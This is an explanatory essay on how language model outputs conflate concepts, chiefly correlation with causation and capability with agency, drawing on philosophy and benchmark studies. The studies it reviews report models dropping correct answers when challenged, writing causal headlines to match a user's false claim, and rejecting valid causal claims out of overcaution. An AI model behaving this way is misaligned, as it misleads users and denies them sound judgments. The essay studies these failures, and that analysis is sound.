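# Conceptual conflation in language model outputs and whether it can be detected from the output alone

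## What does it mean for a text to conflate two concepts?

Conceptual conflation is the treatment of two concepts as one in a passage where the difference between them changes what is true or what follows. People do it, and so do large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text one word or word fragment (a token) at a time on the basis of patterns in their training data. A model's text may report a correlation as a cause, or infer from what a system can do that it will act by itself. Users of a commercial model usually see the text and nothing of the computation behind it, so whatever conflation they find, they have to find in the output. Here is a constructed example:

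> The clinic's new test picks up 90 percent of infections. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 90 percent chance of being infected, and should start treatment without waiting for a second test.

The mistake comes at "therefore". The opening sentence gives the share of infected people who test positive, but the conclusion depends on the share of people with a positive result who are infected. Suppose the clinic tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom are infected, and 5 percent of the healthy people also test positive. Then 90 infected people and 495 healthy people test positive. Only 90 of these 585 patients, or about 15 percent, are infected, so most of those who start treatment at once do not need it.

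A reader can check a passage for conflation by giving each concept its own name, substituting each name in turn wherever the passage relies on the merged idea, and seeing whether the claims stay true and the conclusion still follows. If the 90 percent is the share of infections that the test catches, the opening sentence is true but the conclusion has no support. If it is the share of positive results that are correct, the conclusion follows but the opening sentence is false, so the passage looks sound only when the two readings are mixed. If a passage makes a claim without an argument, only the check on truth applies.

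Both checks matter because a conflation can lead to a true sentence. If the same test were used in a clinic where a third of the patients have the infection, exactly 90 percent of positive results would be correct, and the passage would be right by luck. Sourati, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* that finding a flaw in an argument does not prove its conclusion false.

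### Ambiguity, equivocation, error and loose wording

Wording is ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning. "Bank" has two senses, and "the test is 90 percent accurate" could report either of the clinic's two quantities. An ambiguous sentence may do no harm, since context often settles the sense. Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion only seems to follow. In an example from Sourati and colleagues, an officer orders someone to freeze, and the person argues that running away was justified because it was too hot to be freezing. Equivocation is one way to conflate two concepts, but a text can also conflate them without using any word in two senses, as the clinic passage does.

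A factual error is easier to repair than a conflation. If the test actually picks up 80 percent of infections, correcting the figure fixes the opening sentence, but the inference is still just as bad. Harmless loose wording blurs two concepts where the difference doesn't matter, as when a notice advertises "our 90 percent reliable test" above the clinic's opening hours. The same phrase in a treatment guideline could be a conflation, so a detector that looks only for sloppy vocabulary will raise false alarms.

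Existing lists of fallacies do not isolate conflation. Sourati and colleagues classify equivocation as a fallacy of ambiguity and false causality (such as concluding from a headache on a cold morning that the cold caused it) as defective induction, though both can involve treating two concepts as one. They also assume, for simplicity, that each faulty argument belongs to exactly one class. A good score on a fallacy benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence that a detector can find conflations.

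### Camp's ants

The working test assumes that somebody can say what the merged words refer to, which is surprisingly hard in a case built by the philosopher Joseph Camp. In *Confusion* (2002), Camp rejects the common view that confusion is a kind of ambiguity. *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language*, by Frost-Arnold and Beebe, retells his main example. Fred buys an ant colony, and the shop owner tells him that every colony has many small ants and only one big one. Fred names the big ant "Charley", but his colony has two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. He goes on talking about Charley. Suppose that Ant A is eating, Ant B is not, and Fred says that Charley is eating. It is hard to say what his sentence is about, or whether it is true.

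Frost-Arnold and Beebe set out the main answers, each of which has a price:

| Account of "Charley" | "Charley is an ant" | "Charley is eating" | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with the name have no truth value (Camp) | Neither | Neither | "Charley is Charley" is not true either |
| Simple sentences with the name are always false | False | False | "Charley is Charley" comes out false |
| True if true of both ants, false if false of both (Hartry Field) | True | Neither | "Charley is Ant A" is not false, though it seems to be |
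| Context picks one ant for each use (Philip Kitcher) | True | True if Fred means Ant A | Ordinary inferences turn into equivocations |
| True if true of at least one ant (Christina McLeish, David Lewis) | True | True; for Lewis also false | A sentence and its negation can both be true |

The drawback of the context view is clearest when someone draws an inference. Yesterday Ant A ate only a grape, Ant B ate only a raisin, and Fred watched both. From "Charley ate a grape" and "Charley ate a raisin", he concludes that Charley ate both. Each premise is true of some ant, but no ant ate both. If "Charley" means Ant A throughout, the argument is valid but the raisin premise is false. If the name switches from Ant A to Ant B between the premises, both premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. The clinic passage fails in the same way.

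Ordinary speakers disagree too much to settle the matter. Frost-Arnold and Beebe put the story to 214 undergraduates and kept the answers of the 79 percent who passed a comprehension check. About 82 percent of them called "Charley is an ant" true. For "Charley is Ant A", 31 percent did not know, 26 percent chose neither true nor false, 23 percent chose both, and 16 percent chose true. They split on the sentence whose truth depends on which of the two readings is used. Human judges asked to mark sentences that use a conflated concept as true or false will probably split in the same way.

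In *The Logic of Confusion*, MacFarlane thinks Fred is not equivocating, because Fred takes every use of "Charley" as the same name. He has one mental file folder that receives input from two sources, whereas equivocation would require two folders and frequent misfiling. On Camp's view, calling Fred confused takes a position on how others should appraise his reasoning and does not describe his mind at all. His reasoning can be valid even though his sentences about Charley are neither true nor false. MacFarlane agrees that confusion is not a matter of believing falsehoods, but he thinks it is still mental. Dyslexia, for example, is not a false belief, but a diagnosis of dyslexia still describes how someone's mind works.

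MacFarlane seems to have the better argument here, and it implies that appraising someone's reasoning and finding out how the reasoner is organised are separate tasks, which Camp treated as one. The working test does only the first. *A new kind of semantics for confusion* (Frost-Arnold, 2011) quotes a related complaint by Krista Lawlor against Field's account. Judging Fred's sentences ant by ant relies on a view of what exists that Fred does not share. It measures how far his words might mislead others, but it does not help us understand what he believes. That matters little to a reader who wants to know whether a text is safe to rely on, but it leaves out most of what a researcher wants to know when asking whether a model has a distinction.

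### Three states behind a merged text

A merged text is a passage that contains a conflation, regardless of the state of the model that wrote it. If a language model wrote the clinic passage, at least three different states could have produced it, and a reader could not tell which from the passage alone.

The mildest case is careless wording, in which one sentence runs the two quantities together but the rest of the model's work on the problem keeps them apart and gives the correct figure of 15 percent. In a worse case, the model can draw the distinction but doesn't apply it. It defines both quantities correctly when asked for each by name, but bases its treatment advice on the merged idea. The most serious case, and the only one that resembles Fred's single folder, is a missing distinction, in which the model doesn't tell the two concepts apart however the question is worded.

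Unlike Fred, who has one name for two ants, a language model usually has training data with separate names and textbook definitions for both concepts. It can therefore produce a correct definition without being able to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a small number of predictable ways, so a person who defines it well can nearly always apply it. Nothing guarantees this for a model, so the same exams can mislead. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 percent of those that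 asked them to edit one. On yes-or-no classification, the failure rate was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or roughly 27 wrong answers in 100. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

That is good evidence that a model can state a concept and fail to apply it, but weaker evidence about conflation, since the tasks tested one concept at a time and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) comes closer to testing the relation between concepts. The models in that study could spot a term in the wrong context, but they judged definitions unreliably when the context was right, and even rejected correct ones. The proposed explanation is that training rewards words that occur together, which gives models strong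 knowledge of terms but only a superficial grasp of how they relate. This explanation replaced an earlier one that the results had contradicted, so it still needs to be tested separately.

Researchers sometimes move from claims about a text to claims about the model that produced it without saying so. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 25 models using automated scoring and an expert panel, and named "conceptual conflation" as one of four diagnostics of planning expertise that resists replication by machines. Experts can establish that answers contain conflations by reading them, but it is a further claim that the models lack the distinctions.

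Philosophers also disagree about what it means to lack a distinction. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, separates taking two things for one, which is the kind at issue here, from taking one thing for two, and argues that both are false implicit beliefs about identity. Camp and Ruth Millikan had objected that Fred cannot believe that Ant A is Ant B, because he has no separate thought of Ant B. Unnsteinsson replies that the theorist, who has a name for each ant, can describe Fred's error without first deciding what "Charley" refers to. Goodman, in *Confusion and explanation*, answers that the belief model fails to explain the inferences it was supposed to explain. If confusion is a false belief, asking the speaker directly whether the two things are the same should often reveal it. Otherwise, it is better to examine the inferences the speaker draws.

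### Levels of evidence

How much an investigator can learn depends on what is available besides the passage. The levels below run from the least access to the most:

- One text. A reader with only the clinic passage can see that the step at "therefore" lacks support.
- One text with its source. If the manufacturer's data sheet lists both quantities, a comparison shows that the passage attached the figure for one to the other.
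- Many outputs from the same model. The investigator can ask again, ask for each quantity by name, or change the infection rate and see whether the answer moves with it.
- Token probabilities, the numbers that the model assigns to each possible next token. They show how close it came to a different continuation. Some providers return them and others do not.
- Internals, meaning the model's weights and activations (the fixed numbers that training produced, and the numbers that the model computes as it runs). *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) works at this level. It examines how well models keep pairs of concepts apart internally, from computer science and Shakespeare, through information security and the theory of computation, to hate speech and other speech, where even trained annotators disagree.

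In the strict sense, "the output alone" means a single text and nothing else. In the wide sense, it also includes the source and other outputs from the same model. Neither sense includes token probabilities or the model's internals.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Studies of detectors often use four measures, including precision and recall. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts contain a conflation, and that a detector flags 80 texts, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that contain a conflation, is 50 percent. Its recall, the share of conflations that it flags, is 80 percent. The clinic passage conflates these two measures, because its conclusion uses the test's 90 percent recall as if it were precision.

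F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 below 0.1, with perfect recall but 5 percent precision. When a detector sorts texts into several classes, researchers often report macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class and so gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) used macro-F1 in *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* to score models that classified fallacies without training examples. With a single prompt, GPT-4, now long superseded, scored about 79 out of 100 on short answers with five fallacy types, 50 on a collection with 13 types, and 20 on news and posts about COVID-19 with nine types. A detector's F1 on one set of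 texts may not carry over to another.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits detectors that give each text a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a random faulty case scores above a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It requires no cut-off and, unlike precision, does not depend on how common conflations are. If only 5 of the 1,000 texts contained a conflation, the same detector would catch 4 of them and raise about 42 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent, while its AUROC would stay the same.

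## Do language models report correlations as causes?

Two things are correlated when knowing about one changes what you should expect of the other, and one causes the other when changing it would change the other. A text conflates correlation with causation when its evidence shows only that two things are correlated but it assumes that one causes the other, often by recommending that somebody change one to affect the other.

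Suppose that a new software tool goes on sale to 100 large firms and 100 small ones. Of the large firms, 80 adopt it, but only 20 of the small ones do. Over the next year, 60 percent of large firms and 20 percent of small firms grow, whether or not they adopt:

| | Adopters | Adopters that grow | Other firms | Other firms that grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
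| Small | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 52 (52%) | 100 | 28 (28%) |

Among adopters, 52 percent grow, compared with 28 percent of other firms, even though the tool has no effect. The gap arises because most adopters are large, and large firms grow more often. Size is a confounder, meaning a common cause of both adoption and growth. This is clear from the upper rows of the table, but press releases and meeting slides often contain only the bottom row.

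The gap of 24 points is real, and a bank that doesn't know a firm's size can use adoption to help predict whether the firm will grow. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool needs a different number, the share of firms that would grow if all of them, large and small, adopted it. If all 200 firms adopted, 60 large and 20 small ones would grow, or 40 percent, and the figure would be the same if none did. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the bank's figure of 52 percent is P(growth | adoption) and the manager's figure of 40 percent is P(growth | do(adoption)), where "do" marks an intervention.

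The argument "adopters grow 24 points more often, so small firms should buy the tool" therefore fails the substitution test. The premise is true only if the 24 points are the gap between two groups of firms, but it supports the conclusion only if they are the effect of the tool.

Correlations can still be good evidence for causes. If the firms had tossed coins to decide whether to adopt the tool, size would be very unlikely to explain a 24-point gap, and the gap would suggest that the tool works. So a model can err by accepting causal claims that the evidence doesn't support or by rejecting claims that it does. If a study counts only one of these errors, a model can score well by always giving the same answer.

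### Deducing causes from correlations

The best-known early test is Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each item lists the correlations and independences among two to six variables with names like A, B and C, states that there are no hidden variables, and ends with a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim must be true.

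The researchers worked out the answers by computer. For each set of correlations, they found every diagram of causal arrows that would produce it, and counted a claim as valid only if it held in all of them. A single correlation never fixes the direction of cause. If A and B correlate and there are no other variables, the arrow could run either way, so "A directly causes B" is invalid. A pattern of correlations and independences sometimes does fix the direction. Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If C caused both of them, or lay on a path from one to the other, A and B would correlate too. The only diagram left has arrows from A and from B into C, so "A directly causes C" is valid.

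The collection has 207,972 items, of which about 19 percent are valid. Jin and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,162 of them. A program that always answered "invalid" would be right 85 percent of the time, but its F1 would be zero because it would never find a valid claim. Random guessing gave an F1 of about 20 out of 100. GPT-4, the newest model at the time, scored 29. The best score was 33, from a much smaller model that earlier researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4's precision was 21 percent, so about four in five of the causal claims it accepted did not follow from the correlations.

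The researchers then fine-tuned 17 models on examples of the task, and the best F1 rose to 94.7. To test whether that model had learned to reason about causes, they reworded the test claims without changing their meaning, and its F1 fell to 55.5. When they kept the original wording but renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, it fell to 67.9. Another model dropped from 94.3 to 32.0 after the renaming. A method for deducing causes would work with any letters, so the models must have learned features of the phrasing and lettering that happened to accompany the right answers in training. For the best model, most of the loss after renaming came from indirect causes, where one variable affects another through a third.

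In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) later raised the F1 score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 32.7 to 48.3 without fine-tuning, by having it turn each list of correlations into a graph before answering. Their reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that the model found 118 of 180 valid causal claims instead of 61, but also accepted 191 invalid ones instead of 132. This contradicts their statement that the method substantially reduced false positives.

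Corr2Cause is now mostly of historical interest. The models it tested are old, and its task is quite different from the firms example, where the mistake comes from overlooking a variable that nobody mentioned. Corr2Cause rules out unmentioned variables. Someone who would never mistake the adopters' growth for an effect of the tool could still get a puzzle wrong if it had six variables and a page of conditional independences. Low scores on Corr2Cause show that the models were bad at a formal deduction, which is only weak evidence about how they would report a study.

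### Asking whether a causal claim is justified

Newer models do much better on everyday cases when the question is whether a causal claim holds. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested five models on CausalT3, a set of 454 short scenarios. In one of them, hospital patients who receive Drug X die more often than other patients, but doctors give the drug to the sickest patients when other treatments fail. The claim that Drug X causes higher mortality is invalid. Other scenarios contain valid claims, such as that striking a match caused it to light. On the simplest level of the test, the results were:

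| Model | Invalid claims rejected | Valid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 40% |

The invalid claims were evidently easy to reject, since even GPT-3.5 rejected all of them, but the models differed on the valid ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected the claim about the match as an oversimplification because the match also needed oxygen and the right chemicals. Almost nothing would count as a cause by that standard, so the model's high rejection rate partly reflects a general tendency to reject claims. The two models that often rejected valid claims are older, and GPT-5.2 does so far less. The samples are also small. Chang gives the number of scenarios at this level as 50 in one place and 100 in another, and even with 50 valid claims, the 95 percent interval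 for Haiku runs from 26 to 55 percent.

Chang also tested how firmly the models held their judgments. After each model answered a question about an intervention scenario, Chang told it that the answer might be wrong and asked it to rethink, using the same message for right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 corrected 65 percent of its mistakes and abandoned 13 percent of its correct answers, which left it slightly less accurate because it had made few mistakes to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75 percent of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 97 to 27 percent. Asking a model to reconsider can therefore change its answer without improving its judgment, which matters for any study that uses such a request as a remedy.

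### Direct questions that models still failed

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that varies how much a question about cause and effect reveals about the statistical problem in the data. It has 75 datasets covering 15 kinds of statistical challenge, with five versions of the question for each kind. In the easiest version of one challenge, the question names the confounder, explains how to adjust for it, and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present, where a treatment seems to help patients overall but harms them within every age group. In the hardest version, the question is simply whether the treatment affects the outcome. The ten models tested did substantially better when they wrote and ran code to analyse the data than when they answered from the raw numbers.

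Du and colleagues generated data on people who consumed a drink, made the drink beneficial in one version and harmful in another, and called it either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time. Each model was right in two of the four cases, which is the average result of guessing. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that GPT-4o and Gemini relied on the names instead of the data. In a second example, which used real figures on research grants in the Netherlands, every tested model attributed the difference in success rates between men and women to gender bias or to Simpson's paradox, but a proper analysis supported neither explanation.

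Models also failed a task that psychologists use to study causal illusions in people. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three models 1,000 sets of patient records in which a drug made no difference. For example, 40 percent of patients might recover with the drug and 40 percent without it. The models rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. GPT-4o-mini averaged 75 and never answered 0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 43 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 34.

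Conflation is only one possible explanation for these ratings. Each set had between 20 and 100 records, and to work out that the drug does nothing, a model has to count four kinds of patient and compare two rates. The prompt allowed it to reply only with a number, so it could not write out these steps. A model might therefore get the calculation wrong even if it can distinguish recovery after taking a drug from recovery caused by the drug.

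A companion task about superstitions is weaker still. In one example, the models read that breaking a mirror is said to bring bad luck, along with testimonies that did not support the belief, and then had to say how likely bad luck was after a mirror was broken. The researchers counted any answer above 0 as an illusion of causality. But bad luck sometimes follows a broken mirror by chance, so the correct answer is above 0 even if breaking mirrors has no effect on luck. The scoring therefore treats the probability of the outcome given the cause as the effect of the cause, which is the same mistake the task was supposed to detect.

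### Headlines from correlational abstracts

People more often ask a model to write something than to judge a causal claim. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) tested whether models report correlations as causes when they write. They collected 100 research abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between the number of films starring Will Smith and electricity generation in Kosovo, and asked three models to write a headline for each as a journalist would. Three of the researchers sorted the headlines by hand, according to whether they reported a link, claimed a cause outright, claimed a cause with a "may" or "might", or made no claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines for 35 percent of the abstracts and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22 percent that an earlier study had found in press releases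 written by people.

In a second version, the user falsely said that the experiment had uncovered a causal relationship. All three models wrote more causal headlines. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-mini, at 17 percent according to the researchers. Even with the false statement, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer causal headlines than the other models had written without it. One of the headlines was "Will Smith Movies: The Surprising Force Behind Kosovo's Electricity Surge". The researchers attribute the increase to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what its user believes. They may be right, but a model could also take the user's statement as information about the experiment. Even so, the model had the abstract, and a careful writer would have noticed that the two didn't match.

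The larger study by Carro and colleagues repeated the headline task with 1,000 abstracts. When told to write as journalists, GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines 35 percent of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 29 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17.5 percent. Telling the models that they were senior researchers announcing their own results made only a modest difference, and Gemini's rate rose slightly, to 31 percent. Some abstracts included an explicit reminder that correlation does not imply causation, but GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines for these slightly more often than for abstracts with causal wording.

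The rates depend heavily on the set-up. In the smaller study, the prompt asked for a "catchy and engaging" headline, which encourages exaggeration. Many of the pairs are absurd enough that readers would take a causal headline as a joke. Some abstracts already used causal language, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote fewer purely correlational headlines for those, so some of the causal claims counted may have been copied from the source. But an absurd pair is also an obvious cue for caution, which a plausible pair, such as a software tool and company growth, lacks. The rate for ordinary research could therefore be higher or lower than these studies found. The studies also used models from 2024, and even the worst of those avoided a causal claim in nearly two thirds of its headlines.

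### Okumura's test of business advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) is the only one of these studies that compares direct questions with requests for advice in models from 2026. Okumura uses "causal caution" to mean withholding a causal judgment, and giving reasons, when the evidence does not support one. The test used six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI, each with an academic prompt and an advisory prompt.

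The scenario on decision speed is typical. In the academic version, a survey found that firms which used AI to prepare material for management meetings reached decisions 25 percent faster on average, and the model has to say whether this shows that AI speeds up decisions. In the advisory version, the user wants to propose to the board that AI can make decision-making more efficient, and asks how to explain this effectively. Four models answered each of the 12 prompts ten times, giving 480 replies.

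Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models, then scored every reply from 0 to 3. A reply scored 0 for asserting a cause, 1 for giving a vague reservation such as "please consider carefully", 2 for naming a specific alternative explanation such as a confounder, and 3 for explaining what comparison is needed to establish a cause. Okumura counted replies that scored 2 or 3 as cautious about causation.

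In a further experiment, Okumura ran the advisory prompts again and followed each reply with the request "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships". The share of replies that kept causal caution was:

| Model | Academic prompts | Advisory prompts | Advisory prompts, after the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
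| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Okumura concludes that the models can be cautious but that a request for practical help suppresses this caution. Training that rewards helpfulness might be responsible, though Okumura observed only outputs and does not claim to have shown this. The wording of the prompts makes the figures weaker support for Okumura's conclusion than they first appear.

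Okumura describes the academic and advisory prompts as having identical statistical content, but the full texts in an appendix show that five of the six advisory prompts contain no data. In one, the user says the company would like to adopt AI agents to improve efficiency and asks where to start. Every run was a fresh session, so the model did not have the figures from the academic version, and had no correlation to mistake for a cause. Okumura left the figures out deliberately, arguing that repeating them would have changed the information as well as the framing. But leaving them out also changes the information, because the academic prompts include them.

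The exception is a scenario in which consultants wrote reports 40 percent faster after their firm introduced AI. Here the advisory prompt includes the figure and asks how the user's company should decide whether to do the same. Both Claude models and GPT 5.5 were cautious about causation in all 30 of their replies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in 4 out of 10. This scenario produced 34 of the 35 cautious replies to advisory prompts in the main experiment. So when an advisory prompt gave the models data to be cautious about, they were cautious 85 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the academic prompts as a whole.

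Okumura noticed that this scenario was different and attributes the difference to the wording of its question. "How should we judge this?" calls for an evaluation, whereas the other five prompts presuppose a course of action. That could well be part of the explanation, but the only prompt with an open question is also the only one with data, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Only one of the remaining 200 advisory replies was cautious. Several of the requests assume a causal claim, such as that AI makes decisions more efficient. A model that helps the user persuade a board of this without requesting evidence passes on an unsupported claim. This is a real fault in an adviser, but it is more like the headline writer's acceptance of a user's false statement than a reader's misinterpretation of a table. When the user asks only where to start with AI agents, it is debatable whether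 a good consultant would mention confounding at all.

The choice of scenarios also limits the results. All six are about AI in companies, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Running one prompt ten times shows how consistently a model answers that prompt, but gives little evidence of how it would answer others. Okumura reports p-values below 10⁻²² for the difference between academic and advisory prompts, and acknowledges that the repeated runs are not fully independent. The study in effect compares six pairs of prompts, so p-values that small overstate the evidence it provides about business advice in general, and it provides even less about medicine or public policy.

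Using a model to score the replies is less of a concern. Okumura scored 50 of the replies without seeing the automatic scores, matched those scores 90 percent of the time, and never differed by more than one point. Errors of that size could shift a rate by some percentage points but would not raise it from 18 percent to 100 percent. However, the check covered only advisory replies from Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody verified the scores of the academic or reconsidered replies.

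A bigger problem is that none of the scenarios justified a causal claim, as a well-run randomised trial would have. A model that attached the same paragraph about confounders to every answer would therefore get a perfect score. Chang's results show that models can be overcautious in this way, since the Claude 3.5 models rejected nearly all the invalid claims but also about half of the valid ones.

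The same gap affects the recovery after the request to reconsider. That request contains none of the scoring criteria, but it names the problem. It repeats the phrase about causal relationships that begins the academic prompts, so it effectively turns a request for advice into a direct question about causation. The recovery is good evidence that the models can raise the relevant doubts when someone brings up the subject, but it isn't evidence that they would notice a problem by themselves. Okumura did not try a neutral follow-up, such as "please think about it again", or apply the request to a reply whose causal claim was sound. Some of the recovery may therefore be the compliance that Chang found, where models changed their answers because someone had questioned them. GPT-5.2 was fairly resistant to this, so compliance probably isn't the whole explanation for newer models.

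### When someone acts on the advice

Recent models nearly always spot an unjustified causal claim when asked whether it is justified, but models often let such claims through when writing a headline or helping with a proposal. This is consistent with models being able to distinguish correlation from causation but not always doing so. If they lacked the distinction, they would also fail when asked whether a claim is justified. Whether they apply it seems to depend on whether the prompt raises the issue of causation, since models also failed some direct questions that didn't hint at the problem.

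The size of the gap in current models is much less certain. The main studies used older models, and Okumura's comparison is fair in only one of six scenarios. A convincing test would give the same model the same figures in both settings and use plausible claims, about half of them justified. Until then, a model's success on direct questions is weak evidence that its reports are free of this conflation.

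The conflation is also hardest to see in advice, where it does the most damage. "Small firms should buy the tool" contains no causal verb, so a program that looks for causal wording could easily miss it, yet the advice makes sense only if the tool has an effect. Suppose the 80 small firms without the tool follow this advice. From the 24-point gap, they would expect about 19 more of them to grow. But the tool has no effect, so 16 of them grow, as before, and all 80 have paid for it.

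The next year's figures will not reveal the mistake either. Of the 180 firms that now use the tool, 68 grow, or 38 percent. The only firms without it are 20 large ones, of which 12 grow, or 60 percent. The tool still does nothing, but it now looks harmful instead of helpful, and a model that read these figures in the same way would advise every firm to drop it.

Mistaking the correlation for a cause does more damage if the tool is harmful. Suppose it lowers every adopter's chance of growth by 5 percentage points. With the original pattern of adoption, 47 percent of adopters grow, compared with 28 percent of other firms, so the tool still appears to help. If the 80 small firms then buy it, 12 of them grow instead of 16. In medicine, the same mistake could lead doctors to give more patients a drug that makes them worse.

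It is unknown how often language models lead people to treat correlations as causes. Okumura outlines how bad causal advice might spread through an organisation until nobody can trace the error or take responsibility for it, but presents this as theory. The closest evidence Okumura cites is a randomised trial with 758 management consultants, in which using AI on a task beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgments by 19 percentage points. The trial shows that professionals can rely too heavily on a model's output. It did not examine which properties of that output misled them, so it cannot show how much of the loss, if any, came from treating correlations as causes.

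## Do language models merge capability with agency?

Tests of AI systems usually record what a system does when asked, but readers often want to know what it will do without being asked. A text can present the first as the second as easily as it can present a difference between groups of firms as the effect of a tool.

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it to, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. Agency is, roughly, choosing goals and acting to pursue them. Autonomy is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement.

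### Capability and propensity

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate capability from propensity by how each affects success. More capability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can. One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, and a 1 percent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so only a moderate attitude to risk leads to the right answer.

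For capability, they use a standard formula from the statistics of exams:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a controls how sharply success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. A propensity needs both a lower limit l and an upper limit u, so its formula multiplies two of these curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product to peak at 1 midway between the limits. As u goes to infinity, the second curve approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

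Capability is therefore a special case in this model, a trait that a system cannot have too much of. But in a hacking contest, a stronger inclination to attack might also always help, so its curve would have the same shape as the curve for skill. The score alone could not distinguish skill at attacking from readiness to attack.

To deal with this, the researchers wrote questions so easy that skill should hardly matter. There were about 250 for each of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They tested 12 models on these questions, using system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that pushed each propensity up or down in seven steps. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured propensity followed the prompt with a correlation of at least 0.9. In a few combinations, the propensity did not move as intended.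 Nemotron, for example, barely responded to prompts about introversion (a correlation of 0.12).

A few lines of instruction can thus change what a model tends to do without changing its weights, which is good evidence that a model's capability does not determine its propensities. But the propensities in the study were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and none concerned attacks or deception. Including them also did little to improve forecasts of which questions a model would answer correctly, raising AUROC by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks new to the forecasting program and by almost nothing on familiar ones. These small gains count against the usefulness of propensities less than they might seem to, because capability scores are already meant to predict correct answers.

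### What counts as agency

Researchers agree much less about agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" means only an impetus for action. The paper treats autonomy as a separate design decision, since a developer can make a very capable system ask permission before every step.

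*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics that increase agency, including underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also treats agency as a matter of degree, but includes intelligence among its components. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) includes autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment), the complexity of the system's goals, and the range of tasks it can handle.

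| Account | What increases agency | Where autonomy fits | Where capability fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A greater capacity to form intentions and carry them out | Separate, and chosen by developers | Separate from autonomy, though more tools bring more agency |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification, direct impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Overlaps, mainly with direct impact | No entry of its own |
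| Bengio and colleagues | A wider range of possible actions, goal-directedness, intelligence | More agency means pursuing goals more autonomously | Intelligence is a component |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | A component | Enters through the other three components |

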